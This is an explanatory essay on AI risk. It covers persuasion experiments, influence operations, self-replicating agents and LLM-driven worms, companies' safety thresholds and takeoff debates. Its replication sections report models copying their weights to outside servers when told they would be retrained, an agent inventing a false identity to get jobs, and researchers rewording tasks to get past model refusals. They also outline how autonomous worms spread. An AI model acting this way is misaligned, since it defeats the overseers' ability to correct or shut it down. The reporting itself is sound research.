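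*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of AI persuasion. In it, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with one of 19 language models instructed to change their minds, and then rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference between the participants' final ratings and those of a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

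Larger models were slightly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in training compute added about 1.6 points (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). Differences in *post-training*, the adjustments that developers make after the main training run, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, apparently the same size, differed by 3.5 points in a direct comparison, more than the 3.2 points expected from a hundredfold increase in compute. The newer version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are probably much larger.

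To make models more persuasive, the researchers then trained a *reward model* on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and the reward model chose one. This increased the opinion shift produced by Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. Training Llama 3.1 8B took about 7.5×10^23 operations, roughly a fiftieth of the estimate for GPT-4o and less than a hundredth of the 10^26 that SB 53 uses to define a frontier model.

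If a propagandist can do the same, neither a model's size nor its training compute reliably predicts how persuasive it can become. Safeguards on the largest commercial models would not help, because the propagandist wouldn't need those models. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues warn that people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive systems this way.

But the experiment doesn't quite show that a small model can do this alone, because the reward model that chose Llama's replies was a version of GPT-4o. Training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations instead produced a gain of only 0.26 points, too small to distinguish from zero. An open-weight model could probably replace GPT-4o as the reward model, but a propagandist would still need data on which replies had changed people's minds.

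Methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The models were most persuasive when told to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, and they tended to be more persuasive when they made more claims. Across the study, 81% of claims were accurate. The newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62% of the time when it was told to use facts and 78% of the time when it was given other instructions. Choosing replies with the reward model reduced the Llama models' accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

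The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims. When told to invent information, a large Llama model made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to each person, which many people fear, added less than half a point on average.

These results apply only partly to someone posting a million comments. The people in the study had agreed to take part, and a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A propagandist on social media mostly has to rely on short messages to people who are trying to read something else.

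### Experts, donations and fading effects

Newer models can be more persuasive than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters competed for prize money and were paid to prepare, but the AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. It also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

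Speed seems to explain most of the advantage. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the AI had to write as briefly and slowly as a person, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it.

Both effects had mostly faded among people who took another survey five to ten months later. The AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. A lasting shift of 1.9 points from one conversation is still impressive, but an election campaign would have to reach many people to benefit from it.

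Persuasion is also worth money. In another experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave about 15 pence more on average than those who had talked to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Fundraisers and advertisers would pay for this ability, so Hoel's reader would be right that a persuasive model could do productive work.

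### Paying for an audience

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of finding people for a chatbot to persuade. In its survey experiments, a chatbot was about as persuasive as a campaign video. The researchers then spent $199.74 on Facebook and Instagram advertisements inviting people to talk to the chatbot, and got 55 conversations. Each conversation cost $3.68, of which about five cents, or little more than 1%, paid for running the model.

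They estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 for each person it persuaded, depending on how they recruited people, compared with $100 for video advertisements. This comparison strongly favors the chatbot because it assumes that a chatbot works as well in real life as in a survey, but that an advertisement has only 1% of its survey effect. The median expert they consulted estimated 14%, which would lower the advertisements' cost to about $7 per person.

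Finding enough people is also difficult. Chen and colleagues estimated that talking to every American user of Prolific, a website that recruits people for surveys, would change only about 5,500 minds. Their chatbots are now old, and better ones would lower the cost per person persuaded, but they wouldn't make people more willing to click on an advertisement and discuss immigration with a chatbot.

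### Operations found in 2025 and 2026

Real operations suggest that the size of the audience matters more than the writing. In one case linked to Rybar, a user asked ChatGPT for seven posts in a single request, and six appeared on X from different accounts. The most viewed post had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that follower numbers probably explained the difference.

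The campaign against Takaichi had almost no audience. OpenAI found that the campaign's YouTube videos had at most four views each, and its most popular image on one art website had 108. The user admitted in a report that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described other Chinese accounts that blamed data centres for high electricity prices, and found no sign that their material had spread much beyond those accounts.

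Operations did better when they got material into real news outlets. OpenAI rates operations from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale, and most score 1 or 2. In October 2026 it gave an Iranian operation a 4 and a Russian one a 5 (Johnson 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*). The Iranian operation invented at least seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, though few readers responded to the articles.

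The Russian operation targeted Latin America and ran a fake think tank, whose local employees apparently didn't know whom they were working for. During protests in Bolivia, it released a fake recording in which a water company employee said the government was about to cut off La Paz's water, and the government had to deny it. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operation also claimed to have tricked schools in Peru into holding events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles hate. After a Polish news report about one such event, a Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban on Bandera's supporters.

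AI did little of this work. The Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their bosses, and AI-generated fakes were a small part of what they did. Another Russian front, the International Burke Institute, mostly copied its articles, which is even cheaper than generating them with AI. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* reports that 34 of 36 sampled articles came from elsewhere online. The Iranian case is better evidence that AI helps. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago such an operation would have found it much harder to write articles that real outlets would publish.

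These cases are a skewed sample because OpenAI can study only people who use its products and get caught. An operation that used open-weight models competently might be larger and remain unknown. But any such operation needs a public audience, so a very successful one would be hard to hide completely.

### The case that supply was never the problem

Simon, Altay and Mercier expected results like these, and argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. There is already far more misinformation than anyone could read, so producing more needn't mean that people read more of it. Better quality may not help much either, because polished material can seem less authentic (a point summarised in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown*). They also doubted that personal targeting would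 help, because most people don't pay attention to the messages.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan tested the supply argument on the 2024 elections. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, covered political content made with AI around the world. Half of the 78 cases weren't deceptive. For each of the other 39, they estimated the price of making something similar without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or voice actor. No estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars, according to the passage quoted in the magazine Reason.

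This explains why a large percentage saving can have a small effect. In January 2024, a political consultant paid a magician to fake a recording of President Biden's voice for calls to voters. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that the fake took 20 minutes and cost $1. A voice actor would have cost more, but the consultant could presumably have afforded one. He later faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. AI did not drive the spread of two of the 2024 campaign's major falsehoods, which were about immigrants eating pets and the government's response to hurricanes.

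Schneier's *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election* argues that people share false stories largely to show others which side they are on. If they don't much care whether a story is true, a more convincing fake adds little.

The argument is strong for posts and videos, though it depends partly on AI being used to do old things more cheaply. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) disputes the idea that quality, cost and distribution are the main limits on deepfakes. It found that many creators make their use of AI obvious to avoid legal trouble and damage to their reputations, and that social context helps determine whether a fake catches on. The number of deceptive fakes is therefore a poor measure of AI's influence, but these findings don't show that the influence is large.

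### Swarms and popular chatbots

The main reply to the sceptics is that AI could eventually distribute disinformation too. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn about groups of AI agents that imitate how people behave in communities. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) builds on their work to define a swarm as a group of agents that keep fairly stable identities, share information, adapt to the responses they get, and pursue a common goal with some independence. This definition excludes ordinary bots and fake accounts that people direct closely.

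A swarm might solve the problem of finding an audience. It could spend months making friends in groups about football or parenting, learn what each group likes, and bring up politics later, rather than post a million comments from accounts with no followers. People have always been able to infiltrate groups this way, but paying them to maintain thousands of believable identities is very expensive. Only a few of the swarm's accounts would need to succeed, so unreliable agents might be good enough.

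None of the operations OpenAI described seems to have worked this way, because people were still directing them. Platforms can also remove related accounts together once they notice them, and this risk of exposure makes repeated attempts less useful to a swarm. Swarms may be the most plausible route to a much more dangerous kind of disinformation, but there is little evidence so far that they would work.

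Disinformation could also spread through chatbots that people already use. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. A company that quietly changed its chatbot's political arguments wouldn't need to buy an audience or persuade anyone to start a conversation. This is probably a more serious risk than a small free model, but it isn't an example of danger without economic value, because the chatbot would be dangerous as a result of so many people finding it useful.

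### Whether disinformation can be catastrophic

No operation described here is known to have come close to SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. But it is easy to imagine one that would, such as a fake warning about a city's water that causes a deadly panic, especially during protests. In India in 2017 and 2018, mobs killed around 30 people after false rumours about child kidnappers spread on WhatsApp. Those killings happened in many separate attacks, so they would not have met the threshold either.

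In 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. American shares lost about $136 billion in value and recovered within minutes. The hackers didn't need AI to write one sentence, but they did need an account that investors trusted. An AI system that could break into such an account would have helped them far more than one that could write.

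More worryingly, disinformation might do its damage indirectly. Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* lists persuasion tools among the ways AI could put humanity on a disastrous course before economic growth speeds up. These tools might damage public reasoning so badly that society could no longer deal with the risks of AI. He offers this as one scenario in a brainstorm and doesn't claim to have shown that it is likely.

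Small effects could matter a lot in that scenario. Suppose, for illustration, that bad public decisions have a 2% chance of leading to a disaster that kills ten million people. If disinformation raised the chance to 2.1%, it would add 10,000 expected deaths. No study could detect such a small change, so the argument is hard to support or refute.

Some evidence supports this worry. People in the 2026 persuasion experiments were almost unable to tell when a chatbot was giving them false information. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and people's sense that it had lied was only 0.05. But persuasive chatbots could also improve public reasoning if their claims were true, and chatbots have talked people out of conspiracy theories as well as into them. Much political advertising is also misleading, so an AI that got a fifth of its facts wrong might be no worse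 than the advertising it replaced.

The evidence so far supports treating cheap disinformation as a real harm but not yet as a catastrophic one. That would change if investigators traced even one disaster to AI-made material, provided a person couldn't have made something equally effective for a few hundred dollars. Social media companies could test whether the fear of swarms is justified by measuring whether accounts run by AI agents gain real followers more cheaply than accounts run by people. Testing Kokotajlo's scenario would require much longer studies that follow people outside paid surveys and regularly check whether they can tell true claims from false ones. His scenario would look much more likely if people exposed to more AI persuasion got steadily worse at this and stayed worse.

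## AI systems that copy themselves

An AI system *self-replicates* when it installs a working copy of itself on another computer without human help. Copying does no harm by itself, but it would make a harmful system much harder to stop, because shutting down one copy would leave the others running.

Each copy needs a computer, and somebody has to pay for it. The system could earn the money by doing work that somebody will pay for, as a reader of Hoel would expect. It could also break into other people's computers and run at their expense, without doing anything a customer would pay for.

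### An agent that pays its way

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, consider agents that could fund and extend their own operation without human involvement. Their *break-even condition* is that the revenue an agent expects over some period must at least equal its operating cost over the same period:

E[R] ≥ C

E[R] is the expected revenue, and C is the total cost of running the model, using outside tools, renting servers, paying transaction fees, and redoing failed work.

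Two figures in the paper make it look easy for an AI agent to cover its own running costs. One language model, MiniMax M2.5, reportedly costs about $1 an hour to run in some configurations, or $168 for a week of continuous work. Another developer's agent reportedly earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. An agent with that cost and that income would make a profit of about $32 a week.

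But the two figures come from different systems. Nobody has shown that MiniMax M2.5 could earn $200 a week from blog posts, or that the blogging agent cost as little as $168 a week to run. The $1 an hour probably covers only the model, which would leave $32 a week for everything else. Copies would also compete with one another. A thousand of these agents would publish two million posts a week, and those posts would be unlikely to keep earning ten cents each.

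Skilled work pays better, but agents fail at it more often. Projects in the Remote Labor Index were worth about $600 on average. Claude Fable 5 passed 15.8% of them, so it would have earned about $95 per attempt if the projects it passed were of average value. It would have lost money if it had spent its full $150 budget on every attempt. An agent that chose only projects it was good at might do better, if clients kept hiring it.

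Inverted Passion's *Asking agents to make money to survive* describes an informal test of the same idea. The blogger told two agents to make money by any means necessary and warned them that they would "die" if they ran out of tokens. Another AI model simulated the internet for them. Neither agent earned anything. One invented a name, an address and work experience to apply for jobs, while the other refused to cheat. Both soon suspected that they were in a simulation, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what they would do in the real world. Two agents are also too few to learn much from.

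An agent that supports itself honestly must be able to do paid work, so it can't be an example of a dangerous system that lacks this ability. But its revenue could be tiny. At $200 a week, an agent would earn $10,400 a year, and a thousand such agents would earn only about $10 million a year. An agent could also support itself by fraud, earning money without producing anything of value, as ransomware does.

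### Starting copies faster than people stop them

Even a profitable agent depends on the company that rents it a server, and that company can switch it off. Qu and colleagues therefore add a *persistence condition*, which is that new copies must start faster than people shut old ones down:

s > t

Suppose each copy starts one new copy a week, so s is 1. If a copy lasts half a week on average, t is 2, and each copy leaves behind half a copy, so the group soon dies out. If a copy lasts two weeks, t is 0.5, and each copy leaves behind two more.

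A growing group can still die out early by chance. In the simplest mathematical model, where copies start and stop at random at constant rates, a group that begins with one copy dies out with probability t/s. In the second example, that is 50% for a group that begins with one copy and 0.5^10, or about one in a thousand, for a group that begins with ten. Defenders therefore have by far their best chance of stopping the group at the beginning, when it has few copies.

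Real shutdown rates would not stay constant. Once a security company learned to recognise the copies, it might remove thousands in a day. The most advanced kind of agent that Qu and colleagues describe would respond by changing its own strategies and code, but they concede that agents can't yet do this reliably.

### A worm that runs on its victims' computers

A worm doesn't have to meet the break-even condition, because its victims pay for the computers. Ordinary worms rely on a fixed set of software flaws, so repairing those flaws stops them. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a worm built around a language model could work out a different attack for each machine it reached.

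The researchers used an open-weight model that runs on a single graphics card, the type of chip that does most AI computing. In each of 15 trials, they released the worm on an isolated network of 33 machines, including servers, Windows computers and internet-connected devices, and let it run for seven days without human guidance. On average, the worm gained control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. The longest chains of copies reached a seventh generation.

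The attacker paid nothing extra for each new infection or failed attempt, because the model ran on graphics cards in machines that the worm had already taken over. The worm could therefore keep retrying. Since the model didn't run on an AI company's servers, no company could have noticed the misuse and cut it off.

Models this small make mistakes that would frustrate a paying customer. According to Guan and colleagues, they write faulty code, repeat approaches that have already failed, and lose track of what they are doing. Earlier researchers had mostly concluded that such models were too weak to be a serious threat of this kind. Guan and colleagues compensated for these weaknesses by building software around the model that gave it relevant information when it needed it.

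This is fairly good evidence that a free and error-prone model can be dangerous. But much of the worm's ability came from the software, which skilled researchers designed and have not released. Someone who downloaded the same model would still have to build similar software.

The network was also easy to spread through, because the researchers had given every machine common flaws found in real companies, whereas a real network might have them on only some machines. But they deliberately left out anything that would help the worm hide, so a criminal's version might be harder to detect.

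### Free and commercial models compared

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues at the non-profit Palisade Research ran a simpler test on more models. They told an agent to break into a vulnerable server and install a working language model there, along with the software that lets the model act as an agent. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

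The open-weight models, all from the Chinese Qwen family, copied themselves. The commercial models couldn't do this because they had no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen instead. The main results leave out runs in which the model refused to take part, but the last column of the table counts them as failures.

| Model | Runs without a refusal | Success rate in those runs | Success rate in all runs |
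|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (commercial, February 2026) | 36 of 40 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 (commercial, March 2026) | 36 of 82 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (free) | 48 of 59 | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (free) | 47 of 124 | 19% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4 (commercial, May 2025) | 36 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| GPT-5 (commercial, August 2025) | 47 of 50 | 0% | 0% |

A leading commercial model did best by a wide margin, and newer models from the same company did better than older ones. These results support the view that the most dangerous systems will usually be among the most valuable.

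But a free model, Qwen3.6-27B, was enough. It has 27 billion parameters and runs on one graphics card that costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent. It did far better than GPT-5, which was one of the most successful products of 2025. It also did better than the much larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, so size did not reliably predict success. It matched GPT-5.4, but that comparison is imprecise because, with 48 runs, the free model's true success rate could easily be anywhere from 22% to 47%.

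A success rate of 33% might be enough to meet the persistence condition. A group of copies grows if each one makes more than one new copy, on average, before someone removes it. To manage that, a copy would need to attack two similar servers at an 81% success rate, or four at 33%. A better model would spread faster, but either could spread if enough vulnerable servers were within reach.

Those rates overstate how easily the agents spread, because a new copy that answers requests doesn't necessarily go on to attack anything. In a stricter test, the agent also had to get the new copy to start an attack of its own. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B produced a working copy in only two of 32 such runs. At that rate, a copy would need to attack more than 16 servers for the group to grow. The 81% rate for Claude Opus 4.6 also applies only to the first step, because it installs a copy of Qwen rather than of itself.

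Air and colleagues showed that a longer chain is possible. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada with a single instruction. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, and its copies then copied themselves to machines in Finland and then India. This took two hours and 41 minutes with no further human help, after which the researchers stopped the experiment.

### What made the experiments easy

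Each server in the Palisade experiment had one simple flaw and none of the usual defences, such as firewalls or software that detects intruders. The servers also kept login details in places where real websites rarely keep them. Nobody was trying to stop the agents, and they already knew which server to attack, while a real worm would first have to find one.

The size of the files is another obstacle. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B are about 119 gigabytes, which would take over two and a half hours to send at 100 megabits per second. The smaller models are quicker to copy. A transfer of 119 gigabytes might alert a company's security staff, although AI companies routinely move files this large.

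The receiving machine also needs a powerful enough graphics card, and few servers reachable from the internet have one. Air and colleagues think that finding suitable servers would probably be the main difficulty for a self-copying model outside the laboratory. The worm in Guan and colleagues' experiment needed only some of its machines to have good graphics cards, because copies on weaker machines could use a model running on a stronger one.

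These obstacles may well shrink, since small models are improving and more organisations are buying graphics cards. Defenders may also be slow. Each copy in the Palisade experiment took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for a business to detect an intruder. But that median comes from ordinary intrusions, where many intruders try to stay hidden. A model that fills a company's graphics cards with its own work would probably attract attention sooner.

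### How much damage a worm can do

A worm that did nothing except copy itself would waste a lot of computing power, but it might not cause a catastrophe. The best evidence on how much damage a worm can do comes from two worms that didn't use AI.

WannaCry, a ransomware worm, spread around the world in May 2017 and disrupted hospitals in Britain's National Health Service. NotPetya, a Russian attack on Ukraine, followed in June and also hit companies elsewhere. Its ransom demand was fake, because victims could not recover their files. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study for the research organisation GovAI, estimates that WannaCry caused about $1 billion of economic damage and NotPetya about $10 billion.

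Both estimates are rough. The NotPetya figure relies mainly on a study that found $1.8 billion of losses at eight companies and a $7.3 billion fall in revenue at the businesses they supplied. The figure might be too high, since some of the lost sales probably went to competitors, or too low, since the study left out Ukrainian companies and about three-quarters of the infections were in Ukraine. For WannaCry, Halstead and Righetti extrapolated from costs at English hospitals and say they have little confidence in the result. Their plausible ranges are $1 billion to $4 billion for WannaCry and $3 billion to $10 billion for NotPetya.

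Even so, NotPetya's damage almost certainly exceeded SB 53's threshold of $1 billion, and WannaCry's probably came close to or exceeded it. Neither was worth much commercially, since very few of WannaCry's victims paid and NotPetya was never a serious attempt to make money. They are better examples than Oko of software that was dangerous without being economically valuable, because the damage came from their own capabilities rather than from a connection to somebody else's weapons. However, the Russian government presumably found NotPetya useful, as the Soviet government found Oko useful.

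WannaCry and NotPetya could have done much more damage. WannaCry contained an accidental off switch, which a security researcher found within seven hours, and NotPetya's makers had aimed it at one country. Halstead and Righetti estimate that worst-case versions could have caused about $100 billion of damage in 2017, though better security may have lowered the risk since then.

Both worms depended on an attack tool that the US National Security Agency built and a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked. Halstead and Righetti call tools of this kind *elite exploits*. They work on more than ten million computers, give the attacker a high level of control and don't require the victim to make a mistake. Developing one is much harder than making the rest of a worm. Before 2005, when security was weaker, individual hackers often released worms that spread widely. Many people might do so again if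 AI could develop elite exploits for them.

Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters between July 2025 and January 2026. They asked what would happen if an AI model allowed a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. The default assumption was that anyone could download the model and that it had no safeguards. The median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year.

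Only 17 to 21 people answered each round of the survey, and they disagreed widely about how capable and willing different attackers were. Halstead and Righetti say the figures are useful only as orders of magnitude. The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031 and the median forecaster in 2029, but both answered before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Halstead and Righetti now consider those dates conservative, although they don't think any model available without strong safeguards has reached the level yet.

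The study's estimates don't apply directly to AI that copies itself, because they cover worms that can't rewrite themselves after release. In its scenario, a person uses AI to build an ordinary worm, and the AI itself doesn't spread. A model that could find elite exploits would be worth a great deal to security companies, so it would be both dangerous and economically valuable, at least until somebody releases such a model for free.

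The worm in Guan and colleagues' experiment comes closer to being dangerous without being economically valuable. It didn't need a sophisticated exploit because it could look for common flaws one machine at a time. But it would probably do less damage than WannaCry, which infected over 230,000 computers within eight hours. If every copy of the AI made another copy each hour, one copy would become 230,000 in about 18 hours, but there may be far too few vulnerable machines for that, since many of them would need good graphics cards.

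### Worms that people release and systems that act alone

In all of these experiments, a person told the system to spread. For now, that is also a more likely danger than a system spreading on its own, because criminals and governments already use worms and know what they want from them. Models often refused to take part in the Palisade experiment, but the researchers could sometimes get them to comply by describing the task differently.

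An AI system would copy itself on its own initiative only if it were inclined to do so as well as able to. There is some evidence of this inclination under special conditions. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Given an opportunity, the model copied its weights to an outside server in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. They also cite a study in which more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when the task put them under pressure.

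These studies used situations designed to bring the behaviour out. AISI's tests have found no spontaneous attempts, even though success on its replication tasks rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. A system that can copy itself may have no persistent goal of doing so. Air and colleagues worry that this could change as companies train agents to pursue longer-term goals, because an agent can't finish a long task if someone shuts it down.

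A commercial model acting alone would also face obstacles that a criminal with a free model would not. It would have to get its weights out of the company's computers and find enough specialised hardware to run them. It could install a smaller free model instead, as Claude Opus 4.6 did when the researchers told it to. But installing a weaker model from a different company wouldn't obviously serve a system that was trying to survive, because that model might not share its goals and might refuse to continue.

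An AI system that copies itself on its own initiative is more likely to be economically valuable than a worm released by a person, at least at first. It would have to plan a long operation without a person to correct its mistakes, and a system with that ability could probably do a lot of paid work. A worm can use a much weaker model because the person who releases it supplies the goal and the surrounding software.

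### Why companies stopped using replication as a trigger

Anthropic and OpenAI publish policies listing the capabilities that call for stronger safeguards. Both companies have removed autonomous replication from their lists.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, made replication one of the triggers for AI Safety Level 3. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) replaced the trigger with a "checkpoint", which would lead to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards. The company explained that it had wanted some threshold while it learned more about the threats, but now believed that the level of ability it had first considered would not require those safeguards. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds, none of them for replication. Two are for chemical and biological weapons, one is for misaligned systems in sensitive positions,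 and one is for automated research.

The 2024 checkpoint was the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic was partly concerned about models that might earn revenue and use it to run copies of themselves. Skill at paid software work is a sensible early warning of that, because a model would need such skill to earn the revenue. It is a less reliable warning of a worm like Guan and colleagues', whose model often made errors in its code.

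OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved replication from the capabilities it tracks to a list of subjects for further research. The company said that its account of how replication would cause severe harm was not yet mature enough. To be tracked, a capability must create a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, a threshold that even NotPetya did not meet.

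OpenAI's decision leaves a smaller gap than it seems to, because the framework still tracks hacking. An agent that spread by breaking into well-protected computers would probably reach the cybersecurity threshold first. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the highest level in that category, which requires stronger safeguards. The same reasoning doesn't apply to Anthropic, whose policy has no threshold for hacking, though the company did restrict access to Mythos Preview without one.

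OpenAI also has a separate document for complying with the law, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which uses SB 53's much lower bar and includes "loss of control" among its risks. One example at the top level is a model that can acquire resources while people are actively trying to stop it, which is close to the persistence condition. OpenAI describes most of these levels as exploratory. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company was also rewriting its main framework in August 2026, so its treatment of replication may change.

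Critics objected to both decisions. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticized the company for not explaining the change, although the policy's list of revisions does give a brief reason. Another post, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, argued that a company can't protect itself by preparing only for dangers it can describe in detail. This worry is reasonable for a system that might act in unexpected ways. But if a company didn't need to explain how a capability could cause harm, it would have trouble deciding which capabilities to leave out.

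The 2026 experiments, which came after both companies had made their decisions, make replication look more plausible and easier to measure. They don't show that replication would cause harm on the scale that OpenAI requires. Restoring the trigger also wouldn't have affected the free models in those experiments, because a company's policy applies only to its own models, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI makes Qwen.

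## Whether danger can come before economic impact

AI models could already copy themselves across networks in 2026, when AI had barely affected national output. But those models were a long way from threatening humanity as a whole, which many safety researchers fear future systems could do. An AI capable of that could presumably do almost any office job too, so the researchers argue mostly about the order of events. AI might transform the economy first, giving governments years of obvious warning, or it might become dangerous while the economy still looks normal.

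### Christiano's two doublings

In 2018 Paul Christiano, a safety researcher then at OpenAI, argued that AI would change the economy before it could take over the world. A worse version of a technology is easier to build than a better one, so a slightly weaker AI should come before any AI capable of a takeover. He expected the weaker AI to have nearly as large an effect, and thought investors would have good reason to fund it. If a developer could raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, someone could have raised half as much six months earlier to train one that would transform the world without taking it over, and made enormous profits for those six months.

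Christiano turned this into a prediction that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. At the recent rate of about 3%, doubling takes 23 years. The research group AI Impacts has compared the prediction with economic history.

He called this a "slow takeoff", where *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from having a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. It is slow only compared with the alternative. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example in which AI can do everything people do and its output triples every year. The table shows this growth, with human output fixed at 100.

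| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | – |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7.1% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles in the first four years, and a little ordinary growth in human output would make it more than double. It then doubles again in the fifth year, so Christiano's prediction only just comes true. If AI output grew much faster than threefold a year, total output would double in one year without first doubling over four years. Christiano later gave that outcome a probability of about 30%.

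The table also shows that a "slow" takeoff might give little warning. In year 1, AI adds only 2.4% to output, which a government could easily mistake for ordinary strong growth.

### Yudkowsky's reactor

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI since the early 2000s, replied to Christiano in 2021. He agreed that a slightly weaker AI would come first, but disagreed that it would have nearly as much effect. One of his comparisons was with a nuclear reactor, in which each atom that splits can cause others to split. A reactor can be useless even if it is almost identical to one that works, because small differences in the multiplication factor, the average number of new splits that each split causes, compound. After 10,000 rounds, a factor of 1.001 multiplies the activity about 22,000 times, while a factor of 0.999 cuts it to about one 22,000th.

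He also pointed out that chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that humans have, but far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. Christiano answered that evolution did not select chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas AI developers do try to make their systems useful, so usefulness should improve fairly smoothly.

This is a good answer about usefulness, but it may not extend to danger. Christiano observed that when nobody is trying to improve a feature of a technology, that feature often changes abruptly. Most developers aren't trying to make their models better at helping terrorists, so by his own reasoning that ability might jump. Epoch AI measured a modest jump of this kind in Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability, although hacking is close to programming, a skill developers do want.

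Nuclear energy is an even better example for Yudkowsky than his reactor. Atomic bombs destroyed two cities in 1945, and the first nuclear power station to supply a public grid opened in 1954. The danger came first because a government at war paid for the research and didn't need customers. Christiano accepted that nuclear weapons were the biggest exception to his rule.

Yudkowsky's other argument was that law and bureaucracy would limit AI's effect on the economy. A vaccine that an AI designs in a day still has to go through trials and approval, and an AI that can build houses still needs permission to build them. He expected world output to stay roughly on trend until an AI powerful enough to ignore such obstacles ended the world. These obstacles are a convincing reason for output to lag behind ability, but a much weaker reason for revenue to lag, because companies can sell products such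 as coding assistants without this kind of approval.

### Kokotajlo's two delays

Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, had made a more careful case in 2020 in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He was interested in the *point of no return*, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. This could come long before any visible disaster. His argument goes roughly like this:

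1. If AI makes the world economy grow faster, it will be because AI has gained certain abilities.
2. If AI brings about a point of no return, that will also be because AI has gained certain abilities, but perhaps different ones.
3. Each effect follows its abilities after a delay, and the two delays may differ.
4. So either effect could come first, and anyone who expects them to arrive together has to show that both the abilities and the delays are closely matched.

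Suppose that AI becomes able to do most jobs in 2030, but businesses take eight years to reorganise around it. In 2034, AI becomes able to manipulate a government, and it needs only one year to do so. The point of no return then comes in 2035 and the economic acceleration in 2038, even though the economically useful ability appeared four years before the dangerous one.

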